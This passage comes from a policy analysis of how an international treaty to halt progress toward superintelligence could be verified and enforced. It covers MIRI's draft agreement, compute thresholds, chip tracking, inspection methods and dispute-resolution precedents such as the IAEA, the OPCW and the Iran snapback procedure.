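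A limit on research would forbid, for example, work on more efficient ways to train models. It is the hardest of the four to check, because a few people can do some of this work on ordinary computers, and the result may be only an idea.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a model treaty that combines a compute threshold with a limit on research. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, which could take decades. Scher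 and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign.

The draft agreement sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
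| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or linked together | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

Before a run in the middle band, the developer would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.

The ban would stop leading developers in both countries from training models as large as those they have already built, though people could still use existing models. DeepSeek's V3 used more than three times the permitted compute, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the limit. The EU's threshold for extra duties is ten times the level at which MIRI would ban training. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because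 better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

Even a simple numerical limit needs careful definitions. Chips can do arithmetic at several levels of precision, and less precise operations are faster. The draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. Its definition of a training run also covers later stages such as fine-tuning, so a developer could not avoid the limit by calling part of the work something else.

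### What the 16-chip limit would catch

The time a run takes depends on its size and on the number of chips:

t = C / (n × r)

where C is the total FLOP, n is the number of chips and r is the useful work each chip does per second. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Power for the chips alone |
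|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 70 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 7 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 700 kilowatts |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 70 kilowatts |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 11 kilowatts |

A banned run would take five years on 16 chips, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips. Either way, few people would try it. The limit would also affect almost no private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

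The limit is much less effective in the middle band. The same 16 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in 18 days, or in about a week on MIRI's assumptions. The owner would then be legally required to report the run, but no inspector would be on site to notice if it continued unreported.

Further training of older models is a bigger gap in the agreement. Sixteen chips would reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on such training in about six months, or ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. A small, unmonitored group could therefore take a capable open-weight model and train it past the limit within a year.

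Several small groups of chips could also share one training run. Ten groups of 16 chips would need only about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP if they could be linked efficiently. The draft therefore treats linked chips as a single cluster wherever they are, and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit for everyone at once. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81, and 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about three weeks. Barnett cites estimates of annual improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the same drop would take about a year.

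The compute threshold can therefore last only if the limit on research holds too. This is a serious weakness, because the rule that inspectors can check best depends on the one they can check least. Lowering the threshold every year would help for a while, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips.

### Finding the chips

Detection would begin with each state's declaration. Under the draft, each party would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 chips on its territory, move it to a monitored site if necessary, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed, so that nobody could report chips as broken and repair them later.

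Inspectors could start checking such a register immediately. Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method in which they visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They need not look for every chip. If a fraction f of the chips on a list are missing and inspectors look for n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

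If one chip in 100 were missing, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of noticing. But this works only for chips on a list. Inspectors could catch chips that a state had bought openly but not declared by sampling from manufacturers' sales records instead of the state's register. Neither list would include smuggled chips or chips that the state had made at home without reporting them.

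The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic. Under Scher and colleagues' own timetable, clusters of 100 chips would be registered by day 100, but clusters of about 16 only in the second year. Many governments acting in good faith would therefore miss the deadline, and an inspector could not easily tell them from governments that were stalling.

Barnett notes that new chips are easier to track than old ones because only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and assembly to installation at a declared site. They would also monitor production of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. American and Soviet inspectors once kept a similar watch outside the missile plants at Magna and Votkinsk, but a missile is easier to recognise than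 a chip. China's own chip industry would be the main difficulty, since foreign suppliers could not vouch for what it produced.

Satellites can help find large data centres that a state has not declared. A site with 100,000 H100s needs at least 70 megawatts, along with substations, power lines and cooling equipment that show up in ordinary and infrared images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Sixteen chips draw about as much power as a home electric-car charger.

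These are judgements rather than test results, and some look generous. Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size, although a government hiding a cluster would leave it out of its report. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to focus on tracking chips and not to rely on finding secret buildings, partly because a single training run might one day be split across many ordinary-looking sites.

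A party that suspected a violation could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the agreement's council approved the request, the suspected state would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. A team could certainly recognise a data centre within a day, since nobody can quickly remove thousands of chips and their cooling system. But the team might learn much less about what the chips had been doing the week before.

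### Finding out what the chips do

Most chips at declared sites would be doing permitted work, such as answering users' questions with existing models. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to show that none of these chips were training a banned model. Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle check every part of an agreement without the others. Three of the layers are technical and three depend on people.

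One technical layer of verification uses the AI chips themselves. Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. In a verification system, that software would make each chip keep a signed record of the code and data it had used. This could be the most precise method, but present chips are probably not secure enough. Baker and colleagues found several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets had broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a state could do far more. Owners usually can't repair a hardware flaw, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

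Another layer would use separate devices to copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. A computer that both sides trusted would then compare the sample with the work the operator had declared. This check would not depend on the AI chips reporting accurately, and technicians could add a simple version to existing data centres. A thorough version would have to monitor the fastest connections. These are often built into the same package as the chips, so manufacturers would first have to redesign that hardware.

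The remaining technical layer combines physical measurements with repeated calculations. Inspectors would rerun random pieces of a declared training run to see whether they got the same results. Meters would record how much power the chips used, and from this the inspectors would estimate the total work done:

unexplained work = estimated total − confirmed work

Ten thousand H100s do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so a 10 percent error in the estimate would be as large as a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues, who consider only very large activity, warn that external measurements suit rules that can tolerate sizeable errors. MIRI's ban begins at the equivalent of 1,000 chips for one month. Physical measurements might therefore be accurate enough to enforce a cap near the size of Grok 4's training run, but not the much lower cap in the draft.

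A simpler approach is to limit communication between chips. Chips that are training a large model have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions in text exchange very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to visit the site and watch the cables, but they would not have to see any code. This method would be very effective against enormous training runs, but a single set of 128 chips could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a compute limit as low as MIRI's would require smaller sets or additional checks.

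If every other method failed, a state could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. That would work today, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime.

### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

The layers that depend on people need little new technology. Intelligence agencies already watch foreign data centres and intercept communications, which doesn't require the other state's consent. Under the draft, parties would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide activities from them, as Washington and Moscow did in several missile treaties. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

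Smaller countries could not match American or Chinese intelligence gathering. Baker and colleagues suggest they might rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each would have good reason to report the other. This seems reasonable as long as the two remain rivals, but it would offer no protection if they quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations.

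Interviews and whistleblower programmes take advantage of how many people work on a large model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and DeepSeek's report on V3 named 199 authors. An engineer can expose a false declaration only if he knows what his employer has declared, so Baker and colleagues propose letting employees read some of the employer's claims in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation, cancel any secrecy clause in an employee's contract that would prevent a report, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

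Nobody knows how well this would work. A government could choose a small, loyal team, keep its members under surveillance and threaten their relatives to stop them from talking. The teams may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the work, leaving fewer people to interview.

The limit on research would depend almost entirely on such methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are critical to progress. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments might manage this for a few hundred people. It would be much harder, and intrude much more on civil liberties, if they had to monitor the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences.

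Governments could also offer researchers other work. A centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists jobs in peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills. AI researchers earn far more than those scientists did, so the same policy would be expensive.

### What is ready

| Method | Usable now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting declared sites and counting chips | Yes | Permission to enter |
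| Satellite images and other national intelligence | Yes | Reliable detection of small or disguised sites |
| Interviews | Yes | Evidence that inspectors would notice lies |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Protection in closed political systems |
| Slow connections between sets of chips | Nearly | Trials, and constant physical monitoring |
| Devices that sample data between chips | No | Secure designs, mass production and, for the best version, new hardware |
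| Power measurements and repeated calculations | No | Better accuracy and computers that both sides trust |
| Records kept by the AI chips | No | Chips that a state could not secretly alter |

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. They were hopeful about one type of device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case and checks the chip's work. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years. In August 2026, Barnett still called on governments to fund chip monitoring that would go beyond prototypes and demonstrations and could withstand attack by a state.

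Physical access can make up for some of this delay. If inspectors could live at a data centre and see everything, they would need fewer sophisticated devices. So if governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to accept more intrusive inspections. If they paid for the research first, they could hope for less intrusive ones.

Three of these four works come from MIRI, whose members already favour a halt, and the working paper by Baker and colleagues had not gone through formal peer review. Nobody has yet tested a full system against a government determined to defeat it.

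### How the methods combine

Several mediocre methods can add up to a good one. Suppose that three methods would detect a given violation with probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 percent. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Together they would catch the violation 79 percent of the time. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured real ones for AI.

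The calculation depends heavily on the methods failing independently. Satellite images, sales records and interviews might all fail for the same reason, for instance because the state had put domestically made chips in a military base with a carefully chosen staff. In the worst case, the two weaker methods would catch only violations that the best one had already caught, and half of all violations would escape. An agreement therefore gains more from methods that fail in different ways than from several versions of the same one. Whistleblowers are valuable partly because a state needs people to tamper with sensors or falsify records, and those people might talk.

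A government that wants to cheat will also look for the route with the least coverage. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of catching a secret run at a declared site but a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the government would build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues would then rate the whole system's chance of detecting a violation at roughly 20 percent, even if declared sites had better sensors.

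Using more detection methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent methods wrongly accused an honest site 5 percent of the time, about 14 honest sites in 100 would face at least one accusation. If inspectors acted only when two methods agreed, they would make fewer false accusations but miss more real violations.

### How a state could cheat

The possible violations fall into a few broad categories, and each would call for a different response.

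A state could use an undeclared site. Satellites and power records might reveal a large one, but chip records or people who know about it would probably be the only ways to find a small one.

A country could make chips at home and leave some of them out of its reports. Inspectors would need access to the factories to detect this. This applies most to China, which has the strongest motive to build a supply chain that the United States can't control.

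A company could rent computing power abroad without its own government knowing. The host country or the owner of the data centre would be better placed to notice, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both should have a duty to report it. If they failed to report it, other states could reasonably suspect that they were involved.

Finally, researchers could find better algorithms and train a more capable model without exceeding the threshold. This might break the limit on research, but counting chips or measuring power use would not reveal it.

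The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide when nobody has the right to inspect it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked openly on vaccines and other medicines while secretly developing weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. Nobody could visit the plant to settle the question. The first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. American and British experts visited four of the institutes in 1991 and were met with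 denials and evasion. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Intelligence and insiders eventually exposed the programme, but its large workforce did not lead to an early leak. Fourteen years is a very long time to detect a breach of a rule that someone could break in a month with 1,000 chips. AI developers could also use similar civilian cover, since a data centre can serve ordinary customers and train a banned model with the same equipment. AI inspectors would have an important advantage, because most countries still have to buy their AI chips from a few foreign companies, whereas the Soviet Union could make what it needed itself.

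### What each side would refuse to show

Military and intelligence data centres would be the hardest to open to inspection. Barnett points out that they are a problem even if both governments are honest, because each has to convince the other that its closed sites contain no forbidden work. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less often. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might find this unfair. It could also encourage a state to call more of its sites sensitive.

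American companies would fight hardest to protect their models' parameters, since a thief who copied them would have the finished model without paying to train it. They would also want to protect their code and their customers' data. Chinese companies would have similar worries, and Beijing would probably also be reluctant to reveal how many advanced chips its factories produce, because Washington could use the figure to judge how well its export controls were working.

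Both governments might fear that a list of data centres would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites in any case.

Satellite images and chip counts reveal the least about a company's work. Requiring slow connections between sets of chips reveals only slightly more, because inspectors check the cables and not the code. Power readings also reveal little, but Scher and Thiergart doubt they would be enough to identify a training run that a state was trying to disguise.

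When inspectors do need to examine code or a model, they could use a jointly guarded computer room. The inspectors would supply the computers, so they could trust the results. The host would control the room and everything that left it, so it could be sure nobody had copied the model. The inspectors might take away only a pass or fail result. This would reveal much less than the MIRI draft, which would give inspectors supervised access to all the code and data for every run in the middle band. Such rooms don't exist yet, and both sides would have to agree on the equipment before building one.

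A meter outside a closed military base could at least put an upper limit on the number of chips running inside. A site that drew 7 megawatts could run no more than about 10,000 H100s. But 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in a month, and they would need only about a tenth of that power, which a large base could easily use for other purposes. Meter readings could rule out a secret run the size of Grok 4's at most bases, but not one that broke the MIRI limit.

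### Whether checking will become harder

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide whether they want to. He assumes an agreement like MIRI's and considers 15 developments that would undermine it, including the spread of chips to more owners, training across scattered sites and growing dependence on AI. He then judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

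Some obstacles to enforcement would be reversible. A state that refuses inspectors today might admit them after a frightening accident, and engineers might repair a monitoring system that someone had learned to defeat. Collecting chips that had already spread around the world would be difficult. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo the creation of a model that could itself cause a catastrophe, or an advance in algorithms, since people can't forget a published method.

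Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that could train it, because no one knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Developers make many copies during training, and the parameters of even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem in the MIRI draft by assuming that existing models are safe enough to use. They made that judgement about the models of August 2025, and developers have released considerably stronger ones since.

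Barnett offers no probabilities or dates, and he accepts that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. His conclusion that governments should act early follows only if the downsides are small and the option is worth keeping. Both conditions seem to hold for some of his proposals. The United States and China could trace their existing chips, pay for research on monitoring, and exchange lists of large data centres without agreeing to any cap. These steps would also help with a looser agreement.

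Other proposals would divide the two countries. Barnett wants to keep chipmaking in a few places, partly through export controls on the machines that make chips. China opposes those controls and is unlikely to see them as preparation for a fair agreement. The controls also give China a reason to build more of its own machines and factories, and inspectors would then have a second supply chain to watch.

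## Deciding that a state has broken the rule

The parties to an AI agreement cannot respond together to a satellite image of an unexplained building, or an engineer's account of a secret training run, until someone decides whether it shows a violation. The agreement would have to specify who can make an accusation, who rules on it, by what vote and how quickly, and whether the accused state can block the ruling. The power to block a ruling matters most if the accused state is China or the United States.

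Negotiators could choose among three main ways to decide whether a state has broken the rule. A technical agency could investigate and report to the UN Security Council, a small council of governments could decide by itself, or the two rivals could discuss each accusation in a joint commission that has no judge.

### An agency that reports to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, which in practice always include China and the United States, and the agency's members elect the other 22. The board decides most questions by a simple majority, and no country has a veto. The agency's statute requires the board to report a state's non-compliance to the Security Council and the General Assembly. But ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the board decides when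 a problem is serious enough to report and, in practice, how long to wait before reporting it.

Iran has been through this process twice. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there. The board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, with China and Russia voting in favour. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

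The second case concerned uranium traces at sites that Iran had not declared. The board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and then three times put off reporting it to the UN Security Council. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. This time China and Russia voted against. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, calls the referral "an exercise in futility" because China and Russia would probably stop the Council from acting.

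Sanctions need nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, and China or the United States could veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but this rule does not cover sanctions or force, and members have rarely applied it.

However, a permanent member can't stop the Council from discussing an accusation, because vetoes don't apply to procedural votes. On 27 October 2026 the Council voted 11 to two to hold a meeting on Iran's referral, over Chinese and Russian objections, according to Al-Ahed, a Lebanese news site close to Hezbollah that cited Iran's state news agency.

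### Syria and the veto

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb Syria. The Security Council unanimously promised measures against Syria if it failed to give up its chemical weapons. The OPCW then supervised the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but chemical attacks continued, often with chlorine.

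OPCW fact-finders could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no authority to say who. In August 2015 the Council, again unanimously, created a joint team with the OPCW to identify those responsible. By late 2016 the team had blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for one mustard gas attack.

The Council therefore had a ruling from investigators it had appointed. In February 2017 Britain, France and the United States proposed sanctions on Syrians involved in the attacks. Nine members voted in favour, enough to pass the proposal without a veto, but Russia and China vetoed it. That April, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in October the investigators blamed the Syrian government. Russia called the investigation flawed, partly because the investigators had not visited the town, and vetoed three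 attempts to extend their mandate, which ended in November. China abstained in all three votes.

The OPCW's members then bypassed the Council, voting 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW itself identify who had carried out chemical attacks. A new OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation (see also Wasil and colleagues). China voted against both decisions.

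An agency whose members have no veto can therefore rule against the wishes of great powers. The ruling had some value, since the European Union imposed its own sanctions on Syrian officials over the attacks. But the OPCW itself could take away little more than Syria's vote there. Syria also depended on Russia to protect it in the UN Security Council, while China and the United States have their own vetoes.

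### The MIRI draft's Executive Council

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, accusations would go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

A party that suspects another of a violation may notify it, sending the same message to the Executive Council and to the Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical staff. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and chose a shorter period because AI develops quickly.

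An accuser that is not satisfied with the explanation can ask the Executive Council to help settle the matter. The Council shares any relevant information it has, and can ask the technical staff to collect documents or hold closed meetings of experts. The accuser can also request a challenge inspection at 24 hours' notice. The Council must approve the inspection, and both states must have accepted the inspection team. The inspectors give the Council only information relevant to the agreement.

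The Council then rules on the accusation. If it finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other parties take direct action. The draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser does not have to prove that anyone intended to build it.

If everybody moved as fast as possible after a five-day wait for the explanation, inspectors would enter the site on about the sixth day. That is extremely quick for diplomacy, but 10,000 H100s could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. By the time inspectors arrived, the model might already exist and copies of it might have been moved elsewhere. The draft also sets no deadline for approving an inspection or for the ruling.

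A bigger problem is that the Council acts only by consensus. If the United States or China accused the other, the accused country could refuse to approve the inspection, vote against a finding and block every penalty. The draft's provisions on the Council, inspections and disputes do not require an accused member to stand aside. Adding that requirement would not help while the Council has two members, because the accuser would then decide the case alone.

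The Chemical Weapons Convention handles inspections better. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on these, but their draft requires every Council member to agree before an inspection goes ahead. A two-member council could follow the OPCW by letting each inspection proceed unless both members objected. The draft's limit of 20 inspections a year would keep either side from using them just to harass the other.

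Countries without a seat on the Council have no such protection. If the United States and China both suspected a data centre in the Gulf, they could approve an inspection within hours and rule against the host without its vote. The draft is therefore easier to enforce against the states with the fewest chips than against the United States and China, which could most easily break the limits.

An important exception is training runs in the monitored band. Both countries' inspectors must approve these runs, so either country can stop one without proving a violation. The need for agreement therefore favours caution, and works against it only when someone has started a run in secret.

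Scher and colleagues seem to expect the two governments to form their own judgements in any case. The technical staff would have to give both governments everything they learned. Article XII would also let a party with credible evidence act alone against a site, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can force them to.

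### A commission of two states

The United States and the Soviet Union never let an outside judge decide whether either had broken their nuclear treaties. Under their 1972 agreements limiting missile defences and long-range missiles, they set up a Standing Consultative Commission that normally met twice a year in Geneva. Diplomats, military officers and technical experts from both sides discussed each complaint in private, and nothing changed unless both governments agreed.

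This worked well for misunderstandings. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union complained that shelters protecting building work on American missile silos from the weather also hid the silos from satellites. The United States insisted the shelters were legal, but made them much smaller in 1977. The Americans asked about unfamiliar Soviet silos, and the Soviet side explained that they were command posts. Wasil and colleagues report that a later commission, under the START I treaty, also resolved its disputes.

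The commission had much less success with a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outwards, and Krasnoyarsk is deep in the interior. The Soviet Union claimed that the radar would track objects in space. The Americans raised the matter in the commission for years without result.

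In the autumn of 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to demolish the radar and admitted that it had broken the treaty. It gave way because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which the United States had refused to conclude while the radar stood. Until then, the commission had given the two sides a private place to keep talking.

A commission also stops working if one side stays away. Wasil and colleagues report that, as of January 2023, Russia had not met the Americans in New START's commission since October 2021. No third party could hear the American complaint instead. China could also stay away during a dispute over Taiwan, as it did when it suspended nuclear talks in 2024.

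### Snapback and the Iran deal

A procedure called snapback is one way to stop a veto from protecting a violator. Normally, the Security Council has to approve sanctions before they take effect. Resolution 2231, which the Council passed in 2015 to endorse the Iran nuclear deal, allowed earlier UN sanctions to return without a new vote to approve them. If a participant in the deal notified the Council that Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that.

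Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Votes (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The three countries notified the Council | None needed |
| 19 September | The Council rejected a text to continue sanctions relief | 4, 9, 2 |
| 26 September | The Council rejected a Chinese and Russian text to extend the deal's terms by six months | 4, 9, 2 |
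| 27 September | The 30 days ended and the sanctions returned | None needed |
| 18 October | Resolution 2231 would have expired | None needed |

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the text for the first vote (AP, 2025). Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it. It needed nine votes, so it failed without a veto.

The three European countries had offered to delay the sanctions if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) reports that Russia treated this as proof of progress, while France objected that Iran was still not open about where it kept 450 kilograms of enriched uranium.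 No independent body was responsible for deciding whether Iran had met the conditions.

Snapback also did not require proof of a violation. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain's representative explains that a participant only had to notify the Council of an issue it believed to be serious non-performance. In Iran's case, IAEA reports amply supported that belief. But the same procedure would have restored the sanctions even if the belief had been mistaken, unless the accuser changed its mind.

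### Who accepted the result

China, Russia and Iran argued that the three European countries had no right to use the procedure. They said the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, and had not first exhausted the deal's other remedies, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. After the second vote, Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". On the day the resolution was due to expire, the three governments repeated their objections in the United Nations' *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025).

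A similar dispute arose in 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members, including Britain and France, rejected the attempt, mostly because the United States was no longer a participant. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, and nearly everyone else ignored the declaration. The three European countries had a stronger case in 2025 because they had never left the deal. But both disputes were about who had the right to accuse, and no court had the authority to settle that question.

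The sanctions that returned in 2025 freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals with Iran and restrict its missile programme. A committee of the Council's members is supposed to oversee the sanctions with help from a panel of experts. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American research institute that favours a hard line on Iran, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether the United States and the Europeans could recreate that panel.

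It has failed by that test. The committee did not meet in its first year, and China and Russia blocked even a report on its activities, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). China and Russia also rejected all eight experts the UN proposed in April 2026, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it.

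Britain and the United States maintain that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) reports that Iran told the UN in a letter on 2 December that everything under Resolution 2231 had ended in October 2025. A monitoring team run by Western governments could replace the panel, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The United States and its allies set up a similar team after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea. A team for Iran could publish evidence, but China would have little reason to accept its findings.

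Snapback worked as a voting rule, because China and Russia could not stop the sanctions from legally returning. But they refused to carry the sanctions out, and they vetoed the expert monitoring needed to find out who was evading them. In practice, the sanctions therefore apply mainly in countries that accept their legal force. The European Union, for example, restored its own sanctions within two days, but many of its members might well have supported doing so without a UN rule.

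An AI agreement could use a similar procedure, but China and the United States would have to vote in advance for penalties on themselves. Snapback restores sanctions that the Council has already approved, and the Council has never approved any on either country over AI. China accepted snapback in 2015, when the target was Iran, but that does not show it would accept the procedure for its own data centres.

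The accuser and its partners would also need to be able to carry out the automatic penalty by themselves, for example by stopping a supply they control. If the penalty depended on a UN committee, the accused state could prevent the committee from working. The parties could reduce that danger by appointing and funding the monitoring staff before any dispute began. China and Russia could easily block the Iran panel because nobody had yet been appointed to it.

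### Evidence that others will believe

Governments often learn of a violation from spies or intercepted messages, and they can lose the source if they reveal what they know. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that their 1987 treaty banned, but it did not publicly identify the missile for over three years. Russia said the charge was too vague to answer. When the United States named the missile, Russia acknowledged that it existed but insisted that its range was legal.

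Satellite images are easier to share. At a closed meeting in February 1993, the IAEA showed its board American images of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board then demanded access to them. But images also need interpretation. Ten years later, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite images and recordings as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles. China would certainly recall this if the United States produced pictures of a suspicious Chinese building.

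How much should a suspicious building count for? The answer depends on how many innocent buildings look the same. Let p be the share of unexplained sites that really break the rule, d the chance that a guilty site triggers an alarm, and a the chance that an innocent one does. After an alarm, the probability of a violation is

(p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Suppose one site in 50 is guilty, and the method flags 90 percent of guilty sites and 5 percent of innocent ones. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly good method. A flagged site then has only about a 27 percent chance of being guilty.

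If the state refuses an inspection, the probability that it has broken the rule rises. Suppose 90 percent of violators would refuse, and 20 percent of honest states would too because they wanted to protect secrets. A refusal would then bring the probability to about 62 percent. That would justify further pressure, but it leaves more than one chance in three that the state has done nothing wrong. An agreement should therefore require much less evidence for an inspection than for a penalty. The MIRI draft distinguishes between the two only slightly. It requires "credible information" for an inspection and sets no standard of proof for a ruling, and both need the same consensus.

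Accused states also challenge the inspectors' impartiality. On 7 September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna called on the IAEA to end its "politically influenced reporting", according to AFP. The agency's board had made its finding against Iran in June 2025, one day before Israel attacked. The timing made it easy for Iran to present the inspectors as part of Israel's campaign, although their investigation had begun years earlier.

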